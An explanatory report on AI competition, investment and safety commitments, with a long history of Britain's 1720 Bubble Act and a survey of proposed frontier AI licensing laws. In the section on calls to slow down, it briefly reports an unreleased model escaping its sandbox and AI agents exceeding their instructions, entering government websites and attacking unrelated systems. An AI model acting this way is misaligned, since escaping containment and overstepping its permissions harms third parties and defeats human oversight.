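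The model does not include investors, so any link to finance is an inference. A boom could raise the risk by paying for more competitors, or lower it if most of the money went to one company and widened its lead. In the model, widening the range of capabilities from 0–2 to 0–4 would cut the average probability of disaster with five teams from 45 to about 27 per cent. The total invested is therefore a poor guide to safety without knowing who received it.

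Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. A prospectus that shows rivals how much computing power a company has ordered could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if it protects investors.

The model depends on the assumption that safety always slows development. A developer whose AI agents damage customers' systems may lose sales, in which case some kinds of safety would help it win. The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, whereas a company might expect outsiders to suffer most of the harm, which would give it even less reason to be careful.

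*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which companies race however large the possible catastrophe is. For example, suppose that being first is worth $100 billion, being second is worth nothing, and whoever is first has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both companies equally. A company that holds back while its rival continues gives up an expected $90 billion and still faces the 10 per cent risk. Doubling the size of the catastrophe does not change this comparison. The result would change if waiting made the technology safer or if the rival also agreed to wait.

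### Why a shortage of money is also dangerous

Safety costs money, so a company short of money may neglect it too. Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after unexpected falls in cash flow, and fell after unexpected increases. It also found that a company's value fell substantially as its injury rate rose, so these companies were not saving money in the long run.

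Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. They found that injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially when world metal prices rose, but that injuries fell when price changes only gave a mine more cash.

Suppose a mine loses 100 tonnes of ore when it stops for a day to inspect its tunnels. The inspection costs $5,000 in lost sales at $50 a tonne and $10,000 at $100, so the higher price gives the manager a stronger reason to skip it. A gift of $1 million does not change the cost of the inspection, but it helps a mine that could not previously afford one.

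An AI boom brings both kinds of money. Selling shares gives a developer cash to spend on testing without rushing a product to market, but surging demand for its models makes each week of delay cost more. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, an extra week of testing would cost $130 million in lost sales. A year earlier, the same delay would have cost about $11 million.

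Anthropic's long contracts for computing power also resemble debt. By Cohn and Wardlaw's reasoning, the danger to safety would be greatest if sales fell short of expectations before those contracts ended. For now Anthropic has more than enough cash to pay for safety work, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for any it has left undone.

Workplace studies are a limited guide to AI. Injured workers can sue, demand higher wages or leave, so the employer pays for some of the harm. A developer would pay for a much smaller share of a catastrophe that hurt millions of people, so extra cash might affect its safety less than it affects a mine's.

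### Which companies a boom creates

Booms also change which companies get started. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews research on how surges of money affect which kinds of company venture capitalists fund. A 2013 study by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups first funded in active investment periods were more likely to go bankrupt than those first funded at other times. But the successful ones were worth more when they went public or were acquired, and they produced more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

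This may be because experienced investors use booms to back riskier and more original ideas. If so, stopping a boom would prevent some failures but also some of the best inventions.

A company can go bankrupt without hurting anyone but its investors and staff, so the study offers no direct evidence that boom-time companies are less safe. For AI, the worry is that investors who accept a high chance of failure may also choose founders who take risks with other people's safety. Nobody has shown that these two kinds of risk-taking go together among AI developers.

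### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise.

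Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of its competitors from industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

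It still promises to delay in some circumstances involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
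| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction in risk |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The policy contains no promise to delay when a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when the public would most want someone to stop. This omission closely matches the race model, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

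Anthropic added other obligations. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and seek outside review when a report on highly capable models omits important information. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. It must also publish safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grade its progress on them. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

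Anthropic gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The Wall Street Journal also blamed competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this simplifies the story but does not seem wrong. He also reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic's argument has some force. A pause by one company would slow the industry very little if its customers and researchers moved to a less careful rival. But the argument also suits a company that wants to keep growing, and any developer could use it to excuse continuing. If every company waits for the others to adopt protections, none has to go first. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it is expensive to keep, so dropping it when competition increases removes much of its value.

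OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Two leading developers had therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did.

### Calls to slow down

Later in 2026 OpenAI twice paused its most advanced training, a step Anthropic no longer promised to take unconditionally. The first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The second came in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports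 that the company also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar".

In the same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

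Amodei wants companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits on AI progress, and the United States to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic adopted only the first of these proposals on its own. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult, so he asked for government support.

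OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing AI development and said it would be worth the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

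Anthropic's two-week waiting period is very short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a law binding every company, according to *AI*, a newsletter article by Parekh (2026) that cites Reuters. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. On that assumption, Anthropic's waiting periods would add 84 days in total. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, about the year or more that Amodei said could make a real difference.

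The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 gives a rough idea of how long Anthropic thinks it can wait alone. It is also evidence that competition limits even a company that wants to slow down, although Anthropic chose both numbers and could have waited longer.

### Competition, politics or money

Critics of these announcements suggest other motives for them. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, suggests that a slowdown could help the leading companies avoid stricter laws, block smaller competitors with expensive safety standards, recover some of their spending and hide a technical plateau. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that OpenAI was short of computing capacity in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan while it considered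 a pause.

A shortage of computing capacity would explain slower training but not why OpenAI held back a model it had already trained. A plan to shut out competitors would require governments to make the standards compulsory, and Amodei has asked them to. Neither explanation rules out real concern about safety, since the incidents happened and OpenAI disclosed some of them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a race among a few companies "to win market share and attract investor cash", and notes that Amodei's company was winning that race while preparing to sell shares. He concludes that the industry should not police itself. Competition for customers is hard to separate from competition for investors, because investors pay more for a company that is gaining customers. But researchers would probably race to be first even without a stock market, as governments have done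 with weapons. The boom's main effect may be to let more companies stay in the race and train larger models.

Politics clearly affected what Anthropic could achieve by acting alone. Without a federal law that bound its competitors, a pause in training would have hurt it more and slowed the industry less. But the Pentagon's ultimatum is a poor explanation for the February policy, although Pete Hegseth delivered it on the day the policy took effect. Anthropic's board had to approve the change in consultation with the trust, so the company must have begun work on it earlier. The ultimatum also concerned military uses of Claude, not pauses in training.

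The evidence that money caused the February change is also circumstantial. Anthropic was growing quickly and needed far more computing power, so an unconditional promise to pause could have frightened investors and lenders, but no public document shows that any of them asked the company to remove it. Anthropic's later training delay, from November to January, does not settle the matter either, because the company had just raised tens of billions of dollars. A costly delay just before it needed to raise money would have been a harder test.

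Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the delay was announced. Investors may have expected lower costs or less competition, or the shares may have risen for unrelated reasons. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it makes it harder for a developer to claim that shareholders will not tolerate a few weeks of caution.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, after which those companies became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to build superintelligence by racing to stay ahead, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. Competition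 can have both effects. Companies would more readily copy practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research, than a pause that gave competitors several months' advantage.

Better evidence could come from Anthropic's risk reports. When the company relies on competitors' conduct to justify a dangerous model, its policy requires it to describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how this affected its decision. Outsiders could compare these explanations with the dates of share sales and large contracts to check whether Anthropic accepts more risk when it needs money or only when a competitor is close.

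## The Bubble Act and its effects, 1720–1825

On 11 June 1720 George I assented to the Bubble Act, a law that made it a crime to raise transferable share capital without the state's permission. The ban stayed in force until July 1825. Historians in the 1930s blamed it for holding back British industry for a century. Many now think it had much less effect, but they still disagree about why Parliament passed it and how many useful companies it kept from forming.

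### What Parliament enacted

The first part of the Act allowed the king to charter two marine insurers, the Royal Exchange Assurance and the London Assurance, which had each promised him £300,000. It barred all other companies and partnerships from insuring ships or cargoes, although individuals could still do so on their own account.

The second part contained the ban, which took effect on 24 June. The repealing Act, *6 George 4 c.91*, reproduces its wording. Nobody could act as a corporation, raise transferable stock or transfer shares in it without authority from a charter or an Act of Parliament. Nor could anyone use a charter to raise capital for a purpose the Crown had not intended, or revive a charter that had lapsed through disuse.

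| Person | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Anyone who took part in an illegal company | Punishment for causing a public nuisance, and also loss of land and goods, and imprisonment, under a statute from the reign of Richard II |
| A merchant whose trade the company harmed | Could sue its members for three times the loss, plus costs |
| A broker who dealt in its shares | A £500 penalty, half of it for the informer, and a lifetime ban from the trade |

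Parliament exempted ordinary trading partnerships and businesses that had started before 24 June 1718. The South Sea Company, the Bank of England and the East India Company already had Parliament's authority, so the ban did not apply to them.

The Act condemned undertakings that tended to the "Common Grievance, Prejudice and Inconvenience" of the king's subjects, and "more particularly" the raising of transferable stock. This left unclear whether transferable shares alone made an undertaking illegal or whether it also had to harm the public. If fifty neighbours owned a harmless mill through transferable shares, a strict lawyer could call it illegal and a lenient one could call it legal. The courts gave no clear answer for about ninety years.

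### Why Parliament passed it

Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, while South Sea shares were still rising, so it can't have been responding to the crash that September, although that is a popular explanation for the Act. McColloch (2013), in *A Shackled Revolution?*, traces the mistake as far as a 2009 newspaper article in which the historian Niall Ferguson used the Act as an example of rules that follow a crisis.

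Parliament might still have wanted to restrain the boom while it lasted, and George I gave this as his reason. In a proclamation printed in The Gazette, he complained of schemes "ensnaring and defrauding unwary Persons" and drawing his subjects away from their work, and he promised to enforce the Act. But the Act did not stop the South Sea Company, the largest speculation of all, from lending against its own shares and selling new ones for a small first payment.

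Parliament also had a stricter proposal from Archibald Hutcheson, who sat on the Commons committee that drafted the Act. According to McColloch, Hutcheson thought the existing law on company formation was strong enough and wanted a new body to control share dealing, including the South Sea Company's. He lacked the influence to get it.

Harris's *The Bubble Act* (1994) found direct evidence in contemporary sources that the South Sea Company was involved in the Act's passage, and concluded that the Act was special-interest legislation for the company. The company had a motive, because it was competing with its rivals for buyers' cash. In a later book, which McColloch cites, Harris estimated the nominal capital invested at the peak of the boom at £224 million. A first instalment of a twentieth of that would have come to about £11 million, more than twice what the company collected immediately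 from its June subscribers.

The Commons inquiry that preceded the Act fits this account. John Hungerford chaired a committee on the new subscription schemes early in 1720. In *The York Buildings Company*, a thesis about one of the companies the committee examined, Cummings (1980) notes that Hungerford had close links with the South Sea Company and thinks he was looking for evidence to discredit its competitors.

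The company was probably not the Act's only supporter. The insurers wanted charters, the king wanted their £600,000, and some members of Parliament may have wanted to protect the public. McColloch goes too far in writing that careful study rules out seeing the Act as an attempt at regulation. The same paper credits the company's old Tory allies for the Act, but the Whigs had controlled the Commons since 1715, and the ministers who took the company's free stock were Whigs.

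Patterson and Reiffen (1990), in *The Effect of the Bubble Act on the Market for Joint Stock Shares*, propose that Parliament's motive was instead to protect its income from charters. A promoter could avoid paying for a new charter by buying an old one from a company that had given up its business, and the state received nothing from the resale. The Act ended this trade in old charters.

McColloch objects that a Parliament in search of money would have prosecuted far more people. But promoters who feared prosecution could have applied and paid for new charters without any case reaching court. Parliament's slowness to grant charters after 1720 is stronger evidence against the theory, because it meant giving up much of the income that the Act was supposed to secure.

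### The writs of August 1720

The promoter Case Billingsley made a business of buying old charters. In October 1719 he and four partners bought the York Buildings Company, a London waterworks, for about £7,000. Its charter did not limit how much land it could own. They launched a share issue of £1.2 million to buy estates that the government had confiscated after the Jacobite rebellion of 1715, and planned to use the land as security for annuities and life insurance.

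The government helped the company because few people in Scotland wanted to buy the estates of ruined neighbours. But in March 1720 the Attorney-General, Nicholas Lechmere, called the share issue "an unwarrantable practice" and thought the Crown could prosecute the company. Lechmere wrote three months before the Bubble Act, so the Crown evidently had ways of attacking a misused charter without it.

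York Buildings shares rose from £7.50 in February to £350 in August, while South Sea shares drifted downwards. On 18 August the public learned that the Treasury had asked for writs that would begin cases to cancel the charters of the York Buildings, Royal Lustring, English Copper and Welsh Copper Mines companies. Only the Attorney-General could apply for this kind of writ, called a *scire facias*.

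Historians disagree about whether the South Sea directors were behind the writs. According to Cummings, John Carswell thought that Sir John Blunt chose to attack Billingsley's companies, while P. G. M. Dickson found the evidence more evenly balanced. Cummings thinks that if the directors did intervene, they did so by privately pressuring the government.

Cummings collected the prices below from newspapers. For South Sea stock, they were often about £100 higher than those in John Castaing's price list.

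| Date in 1720 | York Buildings | South Sea |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | £89 | £950 |
| 19 July | about £140 | up to £1,020 |
| About 11 August | £350 | about £900 |
| 18 August | £290 | up to £890 |
| 29 September | £25 | up to £250 |

The writs probably made the crash worse. Many people had borrowed against shares in the smaller companies. When those shares fell, lenders wanted their money back and borrowers had to sell whatever else they owned. Cummings adds that some small investors had been using gains on Billingsley's companies to pay for South Sea shares and could no longer meet their instalments.

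The writs are less convincing as the original cause. By 18 August South Sea shares had fallen about 13 per cent from their July peak. Shares in the two London insurers and the Dutch West India Company had also peaked before the news broke. This timing is not decisive, because the government had been preparing the writs since 10 August and rumours were going round the City.

By then money was also short, and some speculators were paying 3, 4 or even 10 per cent a month for loans. Cummings concludes that prices would probably have kept falling without the writs. The writs may mainly have turned a slow decline into a rush to sell.

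The York Buildings Company pointed out that ministers had approved its purchase of the estates, and by 2 September the government had dropped its case against the company in return for a promise of good behaviour. The company also agreed to abandon a plan under which shareholders handed over half their stock for it to resell. In December it adopted a similar plan, and nobody stopped it.

### Prosecutions and lawsuits

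Accounts of the Act often mention only the prosecution of a promoter named Cawood in the early 1720s, and there were few if any others in the eighteenth century. *'Wealth Makes Worship'* (Taylor, 2002) records a burst of new companies in 1807, and prosecutions began again in 1808.

| Year | Dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1808 | A private person asked the court to prosecute Ralph Dodd, who was promoting a distillery and a paper company | The judges refused, partly because nobody had used the Act for so long, but warned promoters that it was still law |
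| 1811 | The Crown's courts tried Webb and others over a Birmingham company that sold flour and bread | The judges held the company lawful, since the jury had found that it benefited the town |
| 1825 | Josephs sued Pebrer for money spent on shares in a loan company | The judges held the company illegal |

In the Birmingham case the judges adopted something close to the lenient reading, under which a company was illegal only if it harmed the public. It helped the company that its members could not transfer their shares freely. The 1825 decision alarmed investors because the dispute was between private parties, so the Crown's reluctance to prosecute no longer protected anyone. If a buyer had agreed to pay £100 for a share and the price then fell to £40, a ruling that the company was illegal might let the buyer escape the contract and avoid a £60 loss.

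The Act may have deterred promoters even though few were prosecuted, because those it frightened off would never have reached court. Patterson and Reiffen's notes record that at least 27 organisations consulted one lawyer, Pengelly, in the year after the Act passed about whether it applied to them. This is a reason to doubt an argument they discuss by the economist Philip Mirowski. He found that the English share market declined after 1720 but did not blame the Act, because he thought an unenforced law could not undermine a growing market.

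One of the businesses that gave up was a slave-trading company. *'Mr Morice is said to appear at the head'*, a paper on the Act's early effects, describes how Humphry Morice, who trafficked more enslaved Africans than anyone else in Britain, tried to turn his private business into a joint-stock company in June 1720. He wrote to people he knew instead of advertising, and more than 50 were interested, including Robert Walpole. Morice then asked five leading lawyers how he could get round the new Act. They suggested several ways to structure the company, but he soon dropped the project.

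This is good evidence that the Act stopped at least one company with willing investors and an established business. But lost investment does not always harm the public, and in this case Morice wanted the money to carry more captives.

### Companies without a charter

Other promoters did business without a charter by using a trust, in which one group of people holds property for the benefit of another. The Court of Chancery had developed trusts in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries for non-commercial purposes. Businesses adapted them in the eighteenth century, according to *How the Corporation Conquered John Bull*, a review of Harris's later book.

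The members of an unincorporated company signed a deed, transferred its property to a few trustees and chose directors to run the business. The death or departure of one partner could end an ordinary partnership, but members of an unincorporated company could come and go while the same trustees continued to own the property.

The arrangement did not protect members from the company's debts. Suppose a company had 100 members and failed owing £20,000 more than it owned. An equal split would cost each member £200, but a creditor could demand all £20,000 from the richest one, who would then have to recover £19,800 from the other 99. A careful investor therefore needed to know who the other members were.

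A charter offered less of an advantage in 1720 than it did later. Patterson and Reiffen note that in the seventeenth century the liability of a chartered company's shareholders was still uncertain, and creditors could pursue them for unpaid instalments. Lawyers only later assumed that a charter limited liability unless Parliament said otherwise.

Restrictions on selling shares also helped companies avoid breaking the Act, which condemned transferable stock. A company could, for example, require its directors to approve each buyer. But easy resale was one of the main attractions of shares, so restricting it made it harder to raise money. According to the historian Armand DuBois, whom Patterson and Reiffen cite, such restrictions became less common as the century went on. Promoters had presumably grown less afraid of prosecution.

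Harris concludes that the Act had limited legal and economic effects and was not a turning point for the joint-stock company. Promoters could still run unincorporated companies without the state's permission, which supports this view. However, they had to pay for lawyers, accept the risk of unlimited liability and trust that no judge would enforce the Act. Harris's argument is strongest if these burdens were small compared with the expense of obtaining a charter, which promoters would have faced with or without the Act.

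### Did the Act starve industry of money?

Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth, who also studied how Hoare's Bank profited from the bubble, make the opposite case. In *Prometheus Shackled* (2013), they ask why Britain grew so slowly in the early Industrial Revolution despite so much invention. They blame government borrowing, the legal limit on interest rates and the Bubble Act. In a passage that McColloch quotes, they say these policies together "harmed private finance" more than they helped it.

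Parliament lowered the maximum interest rate from 6 to 5 per cent in 1714. Suppose a bank can earn a safe 4 per cent from government debt, and a manufacturer has a 3 per cent chance of failing and repaying nothing. The bank would need to charge the manufacturer about 7.2 per cent to expect the same return, which was illegal. An investor could instead take a share of the profits, to which the limit did not apply, but the Bubble Act made it risky to sell shares to the public. The manufacturer could then be unable to raise money through either loans or shares.

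Temin and Voth's best evidence is about the interest limit rather than the Act. Grossman (2013), reviewing *Prometheus Shackled*, praises their analysis of Hoare's accounts, which shows that after 1714 the bank kept lending to its better customers and probably turned away riskier ones. The accounts cannot similarly show how many companies the Act prevented. Grossman also questions how much one Fleet Street bank can explain about an industrial revolution more than 150 miles away, and calls the book's claim about growth speculation.

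McColloch replies that businesses that needed a lot of capital could get it. Of 50 canal projects between 1755 and 1815, only the Duke of Bridgewater's did without a joint-stock company, and the average project raised £340,000. Manufacturers needed much less. Early machinery was fairly cheap, and they mostly wanted short loans for wages and raw materials, which country banks supplied. When money was scarce, these banks could turn to London firms, which could turn to the Bank of England.

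The canals only partly answer Temin and Voth. A canal company needed an Act of Parliament anyway, because it had to take land from owners who did not want to sell. Parliament's willingness to approve canals is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a brewery or a cotton mill, and Parliament rarely let manufacturers incorporate.

McColloch also points out that manufacturers did not rush to obtain charters after 1825. This would be stronger evidence if charters had become cheap then, but promoters could not incorporate by simple registration until 1844. Better evidence is that few manufacturers formed unincorporated companies while the Act was in force, although promoters in other trades did. Most manufacturers probably preferred a family firm or a small partnership.

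From 1708, no partnership of more than six people except the Bank of England could issue banknotes in England. This law kept country banks small, and would have done so even without the Bubble Act.

### The insurers' monopoly

The part of the Act that created the two marine insurers had a more definite effect than the general ban, because merchants could not use a trust deed to get around it. Those who pooled their money to insure ships broke the law however they arranged it.

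The chartered insurers' monopoly mainly benefited individual underwriters, many of whom met at Lloyd's coffee-house. The chartered insurers handled only a small and shrinking part of the business, and individual underwriters did most of the rest. The monopoly protected these underwriters from new companies, and when would-be competitors asked Parliament to end it in 1810, Lloyd's underwriters were among those who defended it. Parliament did not open the trade to other companies until 1824.

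Fire insurance is a useful comparison because the monopoly did not cover it. The Sun Fire Office, founded in 1710, was old enough to be exempt from the Act and grew large without a charter. Unincorporated companies such as the Phoenix joined it later in the century. Merchants could therefore choose among several companies to insure their warehouses, but had only two companies and the individual underwriters to insure their ships. Differences between fire and sea risks could explain part of the contrast, but the Act is the obvious reason no third marine company appeared for a hundred years.

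The Act may not have harmed marine insurance much. Merchants evidently preferred the individual underwriters, who could judge a particular ship and captain, to the two companies. But since no other company could compete, nobody can tell whether a better one would have won their business.

### Massachusetts and the empire

The clearest case of the Act destroying a business is the land bank set up in Massachusetts in 1740. Coin was scarce there, and the bank issued notes to its members against mortgages on their farms. Boston merchants who feared that the notes would lose value opposed it. In 1741 Parliament extended the Bubble Act to the colonies and declared that it had applied there all along.

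The bank's founders had therefore been breaking the law without knowing it. They had to close the bank and redeem its notes, and each was personally liable. The father of Samuel Adams, the later revolutionary, was one of the directors, and Adams spent years resisting attempts to seize the family's property.

Most research on the Act's effects has concerned England. *The Bubble Act* (Paul, Di Liberto and Coffman, 2023), a collection of essays, notes that historians have considered the Act an "empty letter" there because it rarely came up in court. The contributors ask whether this was also true in Scotland, the Americas, India and Africa. In her *Introduction*, Paul finds Harris's argument about the English economy persuasive but treats the rest of the empire as an open question. Massachusetts is a good reason to keep it open, since the Act ruined colonists there within a year of Parliament's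 decision to use it, even though English judges had ignored it for decades.

### Did the Act prevent fraud?

The best argument for the Act is that it protected investors from dishonest promoters. McColloch suggests that slower growth in the number of companies may have kept out sham firms and restored public confidence, but offers this as a guess. Nobody has measured how many frauds, if any, the Act prevented.

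The record of chartered companies is discouraging. After 1720, the York Buildings Company ran lotteries and traded in its own shares without proper authority, losing £2,887 on one series of deals in 1722. Cummings also describes fraudulent share dealing by directors of the Charitable Corporation, another chartered business. Parliament investigated the two companies in 1732, 1733 and 1735. By 1736, York Buildings shares were almost worthless.

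A charter may even have helped the promoters by making their companies look respectable. Officials checked what a company was allowed to do when they granted its charter, but nobody regularly checked its accounts afterwards. Billingsley's group bought the waterworks for its legal powers 28 years after the charter was granted, so the charter was no evidence of the group's honesty.

The Act did not end speculation. After the market fell again, Parliament passed another law in 1734 against some kinds of options and futures. Promoters launched hundreds of companies in the boom of 1824 and 1825, while the Act was still in force. The stockbroker Henry English counted 624, of which only 127 still existed in 1827.

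The Act may have accidentally protected the investors who wrote to Morice in 1720, because his lawyers could not find a safe way to take their money. He became governor of the Bank of England in 1727, and after he died in 1731 the Bank found that he had obtained large sums from it with fictitious bills.

### Why Parliament repealed it

By 1825 the Act was a threat to everyone who had bought shares in the latest boom. Taylor includes a cartoon about it subtitled "the Ghost of an Old Act of Parliament". Some politicians wanted to improve the law instead of abolishing it. The MP Peter Moore's *Copy of Bubble act*, for example, set the old text beside his draft bill to amend it and prevent fraud in the founding of companies.

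Parliament repealed the Act in July. The repeal returned unauthorised companies to judge-made common law but let existing lawsuits under the Act continue. It also gave the Crown a new power to charter corporations whose members were liable for the company's debts to whatever extent the charter specified. The two insurers kept their charters.

Harris (1997), in *Political economy, interest groups, legal institutions, and the repeal of the Bubble Act*, argues that two simple explanations for the repeal are inadequate unless they also consider pressure from interest groups and the attitudes and institutions of the judges. One comes from the jurist A. V. Dicey, who saw the legal reforms of the period as a victory for laissez-faire, the belief that government should leave business alone. The other is that Parliament repealed the Act because this was best for the public.

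The court cases make this plausible. Promoters had tolerated the Act for decades while judges did not apply it. Once judges started calling companies illegal, promoters and shareholders had an urgent reason to lobby Parliament, and lawyers had a reason to want a clearer rule. A general belief in free markets would not by itself explain why repeal came during a boom, a few months after an unfavourable judgment.

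The legal position of companies without charters remained unsettled after the Act's repeal. In December 1826 Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, printed a petition from the former secretary of the National Stone Way Company. He had worked for six months, signing letters that allotted shares, and complained that the committee refused to pay him anything. Under the common law, people like him still had no simple way to sue an unincorporated company as a single body.

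### What would have happened without it

The number of English companies fell after 1720. The historian William Maitland counted only 26 in the 1740s, according to Harris's figures in Taylor. But the crash could have caused this even without the Bubble Act, because people who had lost money were wary of shares. The Dutch Republic had no Bubble Act, and many of its new companies also closed soon after 1720.

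Scotland is a poor comparison within Britain because Parliament had given the Edinburgh courts power to enforce the Act too. Comparing England before and after 1825 is also difficult because a financial panic broke out that December. The first promoters free of the Act were therefore trying to sell shares to people who had just seen another boom collapse.

The answer also depends on what law Britain would have had instead. In the later book that McColloch cites, Harris argues that the limits on incorporation after 1720 came more from public policy than from any new law. If so, repealing the Act in 1721 would have changed little, because officials would still have refused most charters and judges could still have used the common law against unchartered companies. The Act looks much more harmful if the alternative was a registration system like that of 1844. But Parliament took nearly twenty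 years to adopt such a system after it repealed the Act in 1825, and nothing suggests that it would have done so in the 1720s.

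## Licensing and charter rules for frontier AI

The Bubble Act restricted which companies could raise share capital. As of early December 2026, no American law requires developers to get permission before training a frontier model, although members of Congress have proposed bans and compulsory reviews. Instead, governments regulate how developers behave, outside evaluators inspect them, and some developers have written limits into their own company charters.

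| Rule | Who decides | What triggers action | Sanction | Effect on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | A new federal department | Building a banned system or breaking a pause | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Indirect: nobody could profit from a banned model |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties on general-purpose models | Fines and limits on sales in the EU | None |
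| California's frontier AI law | State attorney general | Failure to publish or follow a safety plan, or to report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed it | Missed deadlines or failed audits | None | None |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, under agreements with each company | Their own findings | Publication | None |
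| Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation | Trustees or foundation directors | Their own judgement | Removal of company directors | Less control for shareholders |
| Data centre moratorium (proposed) | Congress | New construction | A halt to building | Direct |

### Bans and licences

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee an agency that would license the most capable models and take licences away from developers who broke its safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, also called for an AI agency.

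Senators have since drafted bills for government review of models. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* would put the office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would give the job to the Energy Department. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the department would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days, and companies that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day. At its third-quarter pace Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about 0.5 per cent of its revenue, and a developer could choose to pay it rather than comply.

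In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, made the strictest American proposal. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department writes safety rules.

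*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, defines a banned system in two ways. One definition covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whether or not it is dangerous. The Bubble Act was similarly unclear about whether a company had to harm the public to be illegal.

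Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If today's models count as superintelligence, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose their main products. If they do not, both companies could probably keep selling them during the pause, while newcomers could not train competing models. The bill would then protect the leading developers, much as the Bubble Act protected the two chartered insurers and the underwriters at Lloyd's.

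A developer could also move abroad. Bernie Sanders's Senate office answers in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States would pursue international agreements, and the bill's summary adds export controls. Marcus remains unpersuaded in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), where he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

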